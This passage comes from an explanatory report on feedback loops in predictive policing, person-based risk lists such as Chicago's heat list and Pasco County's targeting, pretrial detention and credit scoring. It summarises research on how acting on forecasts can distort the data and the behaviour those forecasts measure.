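Ensign and colleagues reduced the loop to a simple model in which one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, with a different colour for each district. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, goes to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, he or she adds another ball of that colour to the urn. Each day's forecast therefore depends on data that earlier forecasts helped to produce, as happens when a predictive model is retrained.

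Suppose patrols find 11 crimes per 100 visits in A and 10 per 100 in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which here means sending 52.4 per cent of them to A. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, the first finds arrive in about the right ratio. But A then has more balls, so it gets more visits, and its finds reflect the extra visits as well as the higher crime rate. When A gets 60 per cent of patrols, 1,000 visits produce 66 finds in A and 40 in B, so 62 per cent of the new balls belong to A. When A gets 90 per cent of patrols, 91 per cent of the new balls belong to A. A's share of the new balls is always higher than its share of the existing ones, so its overall share keeps rising towards 100 per cent. Ensign and colleagues proved that this happens with probability one, however small the difference in crime rates.

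If the two districts had the same crime rate, early luck would decide how patrols were divided between them in the long run. With one ball of each colour at the start, every division would be equally likely.

The theorem concerns the long run. With rates as close as 11 and 10, and a record that never loses old entries, the drift is very slow. If one ignores chance, the number of balls for B must grow more than three-billion-fold before A's share rises from 50 to 90 per cent. The drift is much faster when crime rates differ more and old records drop out, as they do from PredPol's 365-day window. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. They used two Oakland regions with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The first region's correct share of patrols was 56.7 per cent, but over 1,000 simulated days the model converged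 to sending every patrol there.

Their correction discounts finds from heavily patrolled places. After each find, the officer draws a second ball and adds a ball for the find only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. If 90 per cent of the balls belong to A, the officer adds a ball for a find in A 10 per cent of the time and for a find in B 90 per cent of the time.

| Out of 1,000 visits | District A | District B |
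|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 99 | 10 |
| Chance that a find enters the record | 10% | 90% |
| Finds added to the record | 9.9 | 9 |

The amounts added to the record are in a ratio of 9.9 to 9, or 11 to 10. This ratio would be the same however patrols were divided, so the record moves towards the true proportion and stays there. Survey statisticians make a similar adjustment when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

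The correction adjusts a system's input data, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The forecasts varied wildly from run to run without the correction, but fluctuated around the correct shares with it.

Both the problem and the correction depend on simplifying assumptions. In the model, officers find crime in proportion to how much there is, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail if this does not hold. Patrols in the model also never deter crime, so the true crime rates are fixed and the model can only produce measurement feedback.

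### Crimes that victims report

PredPol's defenders replied that the critics had modelled the wrong data. The company said it used neither arrests nor drug offences, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). In Los Angeles, the target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The owner of a stolen car usually calls the police whether or not a patrol has passed by. Across all reported crime, victims or witnesses make about 80 per cent of reports and police at the scene make about 6 per cent, according to research cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

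Ensign and colleagues extended the urn model to a record that mixes discovered and reported incidents, assuming that residents report crime at its true rate. When the two kinds have equal weight, their formula puts the long-run share of patrols in district A at 53.6 per cent, close to the correct 52.4. With discovered incidents alone, the share is 100 per cent. For the two Oakland regions, the equal-weight formula gives about 60 per cent instead of the correct 56.7. Residents' reports therefore remove most, but not all, of the distortion in the urn model. In simulation, however, PredPol's own algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

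Victims do not report crime at the same rate everywhere, however. Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey that asked about 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Reporting rates ranged from 13 to 33 per cent across the city's 19 urban districts. The researchers trained a model similar to PredPol's on only the reported crimes and had it choose 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometre squares.

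Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the city, at 18 per cent, and the lowest reporting rate, at 13 per cent. The model predicted about a fifth as many hot spots there as really existed. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28 per cent of crimes, it predicted 26 per cent too many. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. Dividing the predictions by each district's reporting rate roughly corrected the number of hot spots, but the corrected predictions often flagged the wrong squares because reporting also varied by chance within districts.

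The simulated patrols in Bogotá did not affect later data, so the map was skewed but there was no feedback loop. The skew can also leave a district with too few police, a problem that critics of predictive policing discuss less often than having too many. A loop could still form if patrols changed people's willingness to report crime. Residents who regard the police as just and legitimate report more crime, according to work reviewed in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025). Patrols that improved or damaged the police's reputation could therefore change the amount of recorded crime even if actual crime stayed the same.

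### The Los Angeles trials

Mohler and colleagues ran trials in three Los Angeles divisions, covering 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately chose 20 squares per shift, and a random draw decided which map officers would receive. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The trials therefore compared two forecasting methods and included no group of officers working without a forecast.

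In the Southwest division, the researchers also scored the maps on days when officers did not see them. The algorithm's squares contained 4.7 per cent of the target crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1 per cent. The scores for these unused forecasts measure accuracy without any effect from patrols, a check that Captain Deployment lacked.

When officers patrolled the algorithm's squares, the figure fell from 4.7 to 3.9 per cent. Extra recording by patrols would have raised it, so the fall suggests that the patrols deterred some thieves. But the fall was from 46 crimes out of 986 to 38 out of 981, which could easily be chance.

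Mohler and colleagues also reported that patrols based on the algorithm cut crime by 7.4 per cent, or 4.3 crimes a week in an average division. The evidence for this figure is weaker than the trial's design suggests. The trial assigned maps at random, but the figure comes from comparing days with more and less patrol time in the squares, which was not randomised. Officers went to the squares when they had no calls to answer, so a quiet day could have both more patrolling and less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody.

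In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) put the corresponding drop for the analysts' maps at 3.5 per cent and concede that the data are too imprecise to show that the drop for the algorithm's maps was larger. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, and several other researchers on the 2015 trial sat on the company's advisory board.

Their 2018 study examined arrests from the same trial. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's. Total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Inside the squares, however, arrests were about twice as high under the algorithm, which Brantingham and colleagues attribute to the algorithm's squares containing more crime. In Southwest, there were 10.7 arrests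 per 100 reported crimes in the algorithm's squares and 10.3 in the analyst's. In the Foothill division, the algorithm's rate was lower, at 8.5 against 14.9.

Dividing arrests by reported crimes does not fully settle the matter, because if patrols led to more recorded offences as well as more arrests, the ratio could stay the same while both numbers rose. The study also did not test whether the usual pattern of arrests was fair, only whether the algorithm changed it. It does show that arrests across the divisions did not rise even though arrests inside the squares doubled. Those arrests could not feed directly into the forecasts, because the model used reports of burglary and theft.

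Trials elsewhere gave mixed results. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime, and one in Pittsburgh that found a 34 per cent drop in serious violent crime in temporary hot spots. Officers in Pittsburgh made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, so a model trained on those arrests would have had almost no data.

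### Less crime, more calls

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides stronger evidence on how patrols affect the data, from a large American jurisdiction that Jabri agreed not to name. In November 2019, its police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose squares. The software kept producing the old list of squares, but officers no longer received it. Jabri compared squares on the old list before the change, when officers saw them, with squares on that list afterwards, when they did not. The comparison accounted for recent crime and for squares on both the old and new lists.

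Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, compared with an average of 9.3, a reduction of nearly 30 per cent. Crime did not appear to move to neighbouring squares. But calls reporting gunshots rose by about half a call per 1,000 squares, compared with an average of about half a call. Recorded traffic incidents may also have risen, though the evidence is weaker.

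Jabri suggests that officers heard shots and called them in, or that residents were more willing to report shots with police nearby. PredPol's data in this jurisdiction included gunshot calls, so the same patrols could lower a square's future score by deterring thefts and raise it by generating calls. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes go into the model. Jabri did not observe the patrols and inferred their presence from the results.

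Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the flagged squares, but arrests of Black people did not fall proportionally.

### Audits and the end of PredPol

Outsiders could seldom check whether officers followed the maps. When The Markup (2021), an American news outlet, asked police departments for records of how officers had responded to the predictions, nearly all withheld the records or said they had none. The Markup also analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 cities and counties, which the company had left on an unsecured server. The predictions fell most heavily on neighbourhoods with larger shares of Black, Latino and poor residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day. Either there were few extra patrols or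 they did not lead to more arrests.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 23,760 predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Officers visited the predicted square during the right shift in only 129 cases, and police officials said that even those visits were coincidences. Patrols therefore could not have deterred the predicted crimes, which made the city useful for testing accuracy. Of the 5,722 unpatrolled predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 0.6 per cent matched a reported crime. For burglary, the figure was 0.1 per cent.

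These rates make the software look worse than it was, because it made 80 predictions a day in a city with about one relevant crime a day. If each of the 139 reported robberies and assaults had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been only 2.4 per cent. The share of crimes predicted is a fairer measure, but it was also low. The software predicted 20 of the 139 robberies and assaults and 8 of the 116 burglaries. The great majority of its predictions were false alarms. Officers ignored the predictions, so Plainfield is not evidence for or against feedback.

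The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and Geolitica, PredPol's maker, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. A SoundThinking executive told The Markup that the company had not bought the code for Geolitica's prediction model, so findings about PredPol do not necessarily apply to the successor.

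Place-based forecasting therefore outlasted its best-known vendor. In July 2026, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still ranked predictive policing among the most debated strategies in American policing. The term is also now used more broadly. In September 2026, Techdirt's *Predictive policing* page relayed a report by 404 Media that "predictive policing units" of the US Border Patrol were analysing people's financial activity to choose drivers for local police to stop.

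Researchers have also turned to auditing crime records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares reports from similar areas and flags areas with unusual patterns, though such a pattern does not prove that crimes are missing from the records. Simulations still tend to leave out deterrence. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, lists as a limitation that it ignores how police presence affects crime.

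### Which kind of feedback

The evidence supports measurement feedback, which is probably modest where victims supply most of the data and could be severe where officers do. The urn model explains how it arises, and the rise in gunshot calls is the closest researchers have come to observing it in the field. No study has yet followed a working system for years and shown its forecasts drifting away from the true distribution of crime.

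Behavioural feedback also occurs in the field, but it mostly makes forecasts self-defeating, because patrols deter the crimes that the software predicted. A model that lacks data on where officers went may then underestimate the risk in a well-patrolled square and send them elsewhere. Mohler and colleagues therefore suggested adding patrol times and locations to future models.

None of these studies found that forecasting crime in a place caused more crime there. Such an effect is possible, because police contact can change how people behave. The Markup cites a 2019 study in which boys whom police stopped more often were more likely to report delinquent behaviour 6, 12 and 18 months later. That study did not test whether a forecast had prompted the stops.

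## Predictive policing of people: Chicago and Pasco County

Some police forces have ranked named people, rather than places, by how likely they are to be involved in crime. People on such a list may notice the extra attention, and so may their neighbours, so a list can change behaviour in ways that a map of predicted crime locations cannot. The best-documented American examples come from Chicago and Pasco County, Florida.

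### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago police began scoring people in 2012, with the help of $3.8 million in federal grants. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the aim was to predict who would, within 18 months, become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. The Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model. The first five produced the Strategic Subject List, which officers called the heat list, and the sixth had a new name and sorted people into risk tiers.

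*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) explains that the first version used only two inputs, a person's first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims. If the police had arrested two people together and one of them later died in a homicide, the other had a first-degree link to the victim. Anyone arrested with the person who had the first-degree link had a second-degree link. The model counted each person's links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and estimated how many times likelier than average the person was to be killed. Some estimates ran into the thousands, which looked like an artefact of the formula, so the developers capped them at 500. In March 2013, after police staff had reviewed the results and made some changes, 426 people went on the list.

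Later versions used a person's age at latest arrest, their arrests for violence and weapons, and the number of times they had been shot or assaulted. They covered everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, whether or not for violence. A total of 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. Gunshot victims with no arrests had no score, because the police had no identification number for them.

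Police used the score to help decide who got a "custom notification", a visit that combined a warning with an offer of social services. It could also count towards selection for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. From March 2015, officers mentioned it in arrest reports. All police personnel could look up the score, but many misunderstood it. One district commander guessed that about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's own data listed 16 per cent as gang members.

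The design allowed measurement feedback. Arrests raised a person's score even if no conviction followed, so a high score could lead to police attention, which could lead to an arrest and a still higher score. However, the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that nobody had updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so for much of the programme's life new arrests had no effect on them. The office called the scores unreliable in its advisory, partly for this reason. The police ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

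### The effect of being listed

Saunders and colleagues followed the original 426 people for a year. The police had refused to assign people to the list at random, but some people with high scores had been left off because their district had many high scorers or because staff used their discretion. The researchers drew a comparison group from 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave the most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, race, arrest history and earlier police contact, then adjusted for the remaining differences in risk score.

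| Outcome within a year | Listed people relative to comparison group | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.9 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.2 to 6.7 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.6 to 3.9 |

The ranges, calculated from the study's standard errors, are wide because few people in either group had any of these outcomes. Being listed had no detectable effect on a person's chance of becoming a victim, but the data could not rule out a large effect in either direction. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list came out, but the same test found a similar fall when the researchers pretended that the list had started up to six months earlier.

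Only the result for shooting arrests was statistically significant, and it rested on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group. If it was not due to chance, it has two possible explanations. The list may have led people to shoot who otherwise would not have, which would be behavioural feedback. Or detectives may have searched the list for suspects after a shooting, making listed people who fired a gun more likely to be caught. The Chicago police told the researchers that they used the list this way.

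Saunders and colleagues tried to separate the two by checking when the shootings had happened, since the list could not have caused those that came before it. They had dates for only five of the nine, and four of those came after the list. The proportion was similar in the larger unmatched comparison group, at 60 out of 68. They thought it unlikely that the list had increased violence but did not rule it out.

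The study also provides little evidence about the effects of warning visits, because hardly anyone on the list received one. Only one of the 22 districts sent its commander to people's homes with a formal warning and an offer of help, and less than 5 per cent of the people on the list were in that district. Commanders had no specific instructions, and most told officers to make contact with people on the list. Those people were 50 per cent more likely than the comparison group to have at least one recorded police contact, but not significantly more likely to be arrested.

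### Robert McDaniel

Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old in the Austin district on Chicago's West Side, was among those visited. The district commander came to his home in July 2013, according to *Chicago Tribune* reporting from that summer, reprinted as *Chicago Police Using 'Heat List' to Prevent Violence* (2013). She told him that he could be killed like his best friend, who had died the year before, and that he would face the consequences if he committed more crimes. A criminal justice specialist with her offered social services. McDaniel had one misdemeanour conviction and several arrests for minor offences. He was probably on the list because police had once arrested him on a marijuana charge with a childhood friend who was later shot dead.

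McDaniel has since been shot twice, and he blames the list. In The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021), he says the trouble began when neighbours saw the police visit him and leave without arresting him, and suspected that he was an informer. Officers' repeated visits to the shop where he worked made the suspicion worse. He spoke to the *Tribune*, and later to a German film crew, hoping to clear his name, but the cameras revived the rumours. Some time after the filming, men he knew asked him whether he was a snitch. A day or two later, someone shot him in the knee from a car. He recalls that a person connected to the gunman later told him many people did not believe his story. In August 2020, two gunmen ambushed him in an alley near his home.

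If this account is right, it is a clear case of behavioural feedback. The police acted on a forecast that McDaniel would shoot someone or be shot, and their action gave other people a motive to shoot him. The case would also be unusual, because the forecast was about McDaniel but his neighbours were the ones who changed their behaviour.

The early part of the chain is well supported. In the summer of 2013, before anyone had shot him, McDaniel told the *Tribune* that his neighbours had noticed the visit and that he was afraid they would take him for an informer. He therefore did not invent this explanation after the shootings. The later part depends mostly on his own word. The Verge could not confirm the first shooting from police records, partly because he did not remember the date, though he has scars and an uncle vouched for him. A surveillance video shows the second shooting, but the only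 evidence for the gunmen's motive, which is the crucial link, is what McDaniel says he was told and what he believes.

He might also have been shot if no list had existed. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) trained a different model on Chicago records. Almost 13 per cent of the 500 people it rated most at risk were shot within 18 months. According to the *Tribune* report, Jacobi Herring, a 21-year-old on the list, was killed in South Chicago in August 2013 without having received a warning visit. At that time, the police had contacted listed people only in Austin.

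Comparing people who received visits with similar people who did not would be more informative than either man's story, but the commander in Austin visited only about two dozen homes. At the rate that Heller and colleagues found, roughly three people in a group of that size would be shot within 18 months anyway, so even a doubling of the risk would be hard to distinguish from chance. McDaniel's case shows a plausible way for a warning to cause the violence it is meant to prevent, but it cannot establish that this happened to him or how often it happens.

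### Visits and fines in Pasco County

Chicago's commanders mostly had no plan for the people on their list, but Chris Nocco, the sheriff of Pasco County, had a definite one. He took office in 2011 and promised to find likely offenders and stop them before they committed a crime. *Targeted*, a 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation, describes how his office chose them. A formula gave people points for each arrest, even if the charges were later dropped, and for being a suspect. It also raised the score of anyone who appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months, analysts reviewed the highest scorers by hand and picked about 100 "prolific offenders".

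Deputies then visited these people at home repeatedly, making more than 12,500 checks between September 2015 and the publication of the investigation. Almost 1,000 people were targets over five years, and at least one in ten was under 18. One 15-year-old, whose only charges were for stealing motorised bicycles from carports, received at least 21 visits in about four months, although he already had a probation officer. Some families welcomed the help with a troubled child, but most of the 21 families the newspaper interviewed found the visits unhelpful or unbearable.

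When people would not cooperate, deputies looked for breaches of local property rules. Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, said his team would measure the grass with a tape. One mother was fined $2,500 for keeping chickens in her backyard, and others were cited for missing house numbers. Rodgers said people sometimes failed to pay, which led to a warrant for their arrest. He also said his captain had told him to make the visits aggressive enough that the targets would want to move. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) quotes a deputy's internal email that described the goal as getting people "to move away or go to prison". Wilson works for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that sued the sheriff.

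Much of this is measurement feedback. Long grass and missing house numbers are common, and deputies recorded them at these addresses because they went there in response to the forecast. But some of the recorded offences could not have happened without a visit. In 2015 or 2016, deputies saw a teenage target through the window of his home with a friend who was smoking a cigarette. The boys would not come out, and the target's father, Robert Jones, refused to make them. The deputies arrested Jones for resisting an officer and for contributing to the delinquency of a minor. He was never convicted. Another parent, Tammy Heilman, pleaded guilty to charges arising from two arrests, including resisting an officer and battery. Her lawyers at the Institute for Justice say that one of the arrests began when she declined to talk to a deputy who had come to ask about her son.

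Such arrests create new recorded offences, and sometimes real ones, but not the burglaries and thefts that the programme was meant to predict. It is unclear whether the visits affected burglary and theft. The sheriff's office pointed to a fall in property crime since 2011, but the *Times* found a similar fall in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby. Violent crime rose in Pasco but in none of the others. This is consistent with the programme having made matters worse, but one county's crime trend has too many possible causes to show that it did.

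Jones, Heilman and two others sued in March 2021. In *Taylor v. Nocco* (2024), a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida held that the sheriff's written policies did not violate the constitution on their face, and left it to a trial to decide whether deputies had violated it in practice. The sheriff's office counted 229 visits in 2021 and two in 2022, and attributed the drop to staff shortages and a new focus on fentanyl. In January 2023, it started a smaller programme for "focused offenders", which uses no scores.

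The two sides settled in December 2024, just before trial. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) acknowledges that deputies' visits went beyond what any member of the public may do at a stranger's door, and that they interfered with the plaintiffs' family relationships and liberty. The plaintiffs received $105,000, and the sheriff agreed not to run a similar programme again. Wilson presents the settlement as an admission that the programme was unconstitutional, but the agreement also states that the sheriff denies liability.

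### Evidence from pretrial detention

Neither list provides a clean test of whether treating people as dangerous makes them more likely to offend. Research on pretrial detention comes closer. After an arrest in the United States, a judge or magistrate decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what terms, partly by predicting whether the defendant will commit another crime or fail to return to court. Many defendants stay in jail because they cannot pay bail. The prediction may come from a person rather than a model, but researchers can measure the effects of the resulting decision across many thousands of cases.

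Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, studied more than 380,000 misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They compared detained and released defendants who had similar charges, bail amounts, criminal histories and backgrounds. Detained defendants initially picked up fewer new charges, as expected of people in custody, but the difference soon reversed. Eighteen months after the bail hearing, detention was associated with about 30 per cent more new felony charges and 20 per cent more new misdemeanour charges. Detained defendants were also 25 per cent more likely to plead guilty, often because a plea was the quickest way to get home.

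Matching on records cannot account for anything the court noticed about a defendant that the records omit. If the court detained the more dangerous of two people who looked alike on paper, detention would appear to cause crime that would have happened anyway. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, avoided this problem by comparing defendants assigned to strict and lenient bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County. Because assignment is close to random, the two groups are alike on average, and differences in what happens to them later can be traced to detention.

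The results apply to defendants whom a strict judge would detain and a lenient one would release. For them, detention prevented crime while they were in custody and increased it after their cases had ended. The two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving no detectable net effect on future crime. Detention also raised the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, mainly through guilty pleas, and made people less likely to hold a formal job later. Both are plausible reasons for the later increase in crime.

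An invented example shows how this pattern could mislead someone checking a forecast. Suppose that, out of 100 released defendants, 10 offend before their trial and 20 others offend afterwards. Out of 100 similar defendants in detention, none can offend before trial but 30 offend afterwards, so the total is 30 in each group. An auditor who looked only at the period after trial would see 30 offenders among the detained defendants, whom the court had rated dangerous, and 20 among those released. The auditor would conclude that the court had judged the risk correctly, even though the two groups were equally dangerous to begin with and detention caused the gap.

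These two studies are the best available evidence that acting on a high-risk label can increase later offending, but they counted new charges or arrests, not offences. A person with a fresh conviction may attract more police attention, so part of the later increase could reflect closer policing rather than more offending. Detention is also far harsher than a warning visit, so the studies do not show that adding someone's name to a list or knocking on their door would have the same effect.

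### The European ban and new British projects

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. It also generally does not cover forecasts about places.

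The Act justifies the ban by the presumption of innocence, on the principle that people should be judged on what they have actually done. That objection would apply even if the predictions caused no feedback. The ban's reach depends on the word "solely". A score that went straight from a database to a patrol officer would probably be illegal. Pasco's list, which analysts edited by hand, would be a harder case, although their involvement did little to protect the people on it.

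Britain, which is outside the EU, has continued to work on such predictions. In April 2025, the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, which used police and government data to look for characteristics that raise the risk of someone committing murder. The ministry, which later renamed the study "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", said it was for research only and used data only on people with at least one conviction. Statewatch argued that the documents also allowed for the use of data on victims and on people's mental health. Once probation officers or police begin to use such predictions, researchers can no longer test their accuracy without feedback.

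London's Metropolitan Police has used a ranking of this sort since 2023. Its V100 programme uses crime data to identify the 100 men who pose the greatest danger to women and girls, so that officers can pursue them. In January 2026, Andy Marsh, the head of the College of Policing, described plans for a national version covering 1,000 men. These lists start from reported offences against particular victims, a firmer basis than Chicago's links between people arrested together. But a high arrest rate among the 1,000 would not show that the ranking was accurate, because detectives will investigate those men most closely.

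## Credit scores and ratings that raise the risk of default

Lenders also rank people by risk, but missed payments are easier to observe than crime because they appear in the lender's records however closely anyone watches the borrower. Measurement feedback is therefore a smaller problem than in policing, and the main concern is behavioural feedback. A lender that expects someone to default charges a higher interest rate or refuses the loan, and either can leave that person short of money.

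### From a score to a missed payment

Suppose a borrower wants to borrow $10,000 for five years and can spare $250 a month. At an annual interest rate of 10 per cent, she pays $212 a month and has $38 left over. At 20 per cent, she owes $265 a month, which is $15 more than she can spare. Over the life of the loan, the higher rate costs her about $3,150 more.

What a lender would learn from such cases depends on how strongly the payment affects default, which has to be assumed here. Suppose that 15 per cent of borrowers with her record default when they pay 10 per cent interest, and that each further point of interest adds 0.3 points to the default rate. The lender charges 5 per cent plus the predicted default rate. From its old data, the lender predicts 15 per cent, so it charges 20 per cent, and 18 per cent of these borrowers default. Retraining raises the prediction to 18 per cent and the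 interest rate to 23 per cent, and defaults rise to 18.9 per cent. With repeated retraining, the default rate settles at 19.3 per cent and the interest rate at 24.3 per cent, at which she pays $289 a month. The forecast is then correct, but more than four points of the default rate result from the lender charging more than 10 per cent interest. The size of this effect depends on the assumed 0.3 points.

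Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender could address this by predicting default separately for each interest rate it might charge. In the example, the model would predict a 15 per cent chance of default at an interest rate of 10 per cent and an 18 per cent chance at a rate of 20 per cent, so the lender could see how its own rate affects the risk. The lender would need data on similar borrowers who paid different rates to fit such a model.

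Refusals are harder to learn from because a rejected applicant never produces a repayment record that could show that the lender was wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem in a simulated population of 100,000 people, built from data on FICO scores, a widely used American credit score. It is also unclear whether a refusal raises or lowers the risk of default. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) points out that a loan can make default less likely by helping someone through a cash shortage, or more likely by adding to their debts.

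### A simulation of borrowers who adapt

Perdomo and colleagues introduce performative prediction with the example of a high interest rate that causes default, but in their credit simulation, borrowers react by changing what the lender sees. They took a public credit-scoring dataset from the data science competition site Kaggle and selected equal numbers of people who had and had not defaulted. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, predicted default from features such as monthly income and the number of open credit lines. Simulated borrowers could change some features, such as credit lines, but not others, such as age.

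Let θ be the weight that the model gives to a feature, x the borrower's original value and x′ the new one. Each borrower chooses x′ to maximise

−θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2ε)

The first term rewards a lower predicted risk, and the second is the cost of making the change. The best choice is

x′ = x − εθ

Borrowers therefore reduce the features that raise their predicted risk, and do so more when ε is large, because changes are then easier to make. If the weights on these features differ by d between two models, the borrowers' features differ by εd, so ε is the sensitivity in the convergence theorem. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small, but the successive models diverged when it was too large.

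Perdomo and colleagues modelled the borrowers' response rather than observing it. They also kept each person's outcome fixed, so nobody in the simulation defaulted because of a score. The simulation shows how a lender can lose track of who is risky, but it does not test whether scores raise the risk of default.

Real borrowers adapt to lenders' rules. Narayanan, Suri and Bharadwaj (2026), in *Interest Rate Caps, Competition, and Strategic Borrowing*, studied a Kenyan cap on interest rates that exempted the mobile-phone lending service M-Shwari. Riskier borrowers responded by saving more to raise their credit limits. Unlike the changes in the simulation, extra savings may make a person less likely to default.

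### What a higher rate does to a borrower

Lenders charge more to people they already consider risky, so comparing borrowers who pay high and low rates does not show how the rate itself affects defaults. Offering rates at random removes this bias, but it does not show how much of any increase in defaults comes from borrowers struggling with the high rate and how much from safer customers borrowing elsewhere. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates the second effect in a market where the share of risky borrowers grows although no individual becomes riskier.

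Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated the two effects in an experiment with a South African company that made small, mostly four-month loans, typically at 200 per cent a year. In 2003, the company wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment histories, offered each a randomly chosen interest rate, and made 4,348 loans. After approving the loans, it unexpectedly gave 41 per cent of borrowers a lower rate than their letter had offered. Karlan and Zinman could then compare borrowers who had accepted the same offer but paid different rates, to find the effect of the rate itself, and borrowers who had accepted different offers but paid the same rate, to find what kind of customer each offer attracted. In a third random draw, the company promised 47 per cent of borrowers that they could keep their rate on new loans for a year if they stayed in good standing.

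The rate itself had little detectable effect on default. About 12 per cent of loans ended up in collection, and cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point lowered that share by an estimated 0.1 points. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 1.1 points to a rise of about 0.9, so a moderate effect remains possible. The same cut reduced the share of months in which a borrower was behind by about 3 per cent, but that result was only marginally significant. The rate in the letter had no statistically significant effect on default either. But the promise of cheap future loans cut default by between 13 and 21 per cent, depending on the measure.

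The effect may be weak partly because interest is a small part of each instalment on such a short loan. The average discount of 3.5 percentage points a month would reduce the instalments on a four-month loan by less than a tenth for a client whose normal rate was 11.75 per cent a month. These clients had also repaid earlier loans, and the experiment never raised anyone's rate above the normal level. The result for future loans suggests that a bad score could also cause default by leading people to expect that lenders will turn them away in future, which gives them less to gain by keeping up their payments.

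Payments changed much more during the American mortgage crisis. Fuster and Willen (2017), in *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default*, studied mortgages whose interest rate was fixed for the first few years and then followed market rates. They used falls in the rate because increases give misleading results if safe borrowers refinance to avoid them. Suppose that 50 safe borrowers each have a 1 per cent chance of falling behind in a given month and 50 risky ones have a 3 per cent chance, for an average of 2 per cent. If 40 of the safe borrowers refinance before a rate rise, the average of those who remain is 2.7 per cent, even if the rise has no effect on anyone. In the years after 2008, market rates were falling, so borrowers had little reason to refinance. Most also owed more than their homes were worth, which made refinancing hard.

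Fuster and Willen studied 221,561 loans from 2005 and 2006. Borrowers paid only interest for the first ten years, so a fall in the interest rate directly lowered their payments. On loans that reset after five years, the share of borrowers falling 60 days behind each month dropped from 1.7 per cent three months before the reset to 0.5 per cent three months after it. Loans of the same age that had not yet reset showed no similar drop. After adjusting for other influences, Fuster and Willen estimated that halving the payment cut the monthly risk by about 55 per cent. The effect was large even for people who owed far more than their homes were worth.

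Borrowers could have foreseen the lower payments, but there was little sign that they kept paying because they expected them. Many may have run out of cash before the reset. People who chose these mortgages may have been unusually short of money, although the effect was about as large among those with high credit scores. The study measured payment reductions, and an increase of the same size might have a different effect. Still, the study is strong evidence that payment size can affect default, which the credit loop requires.

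### When only the score changes

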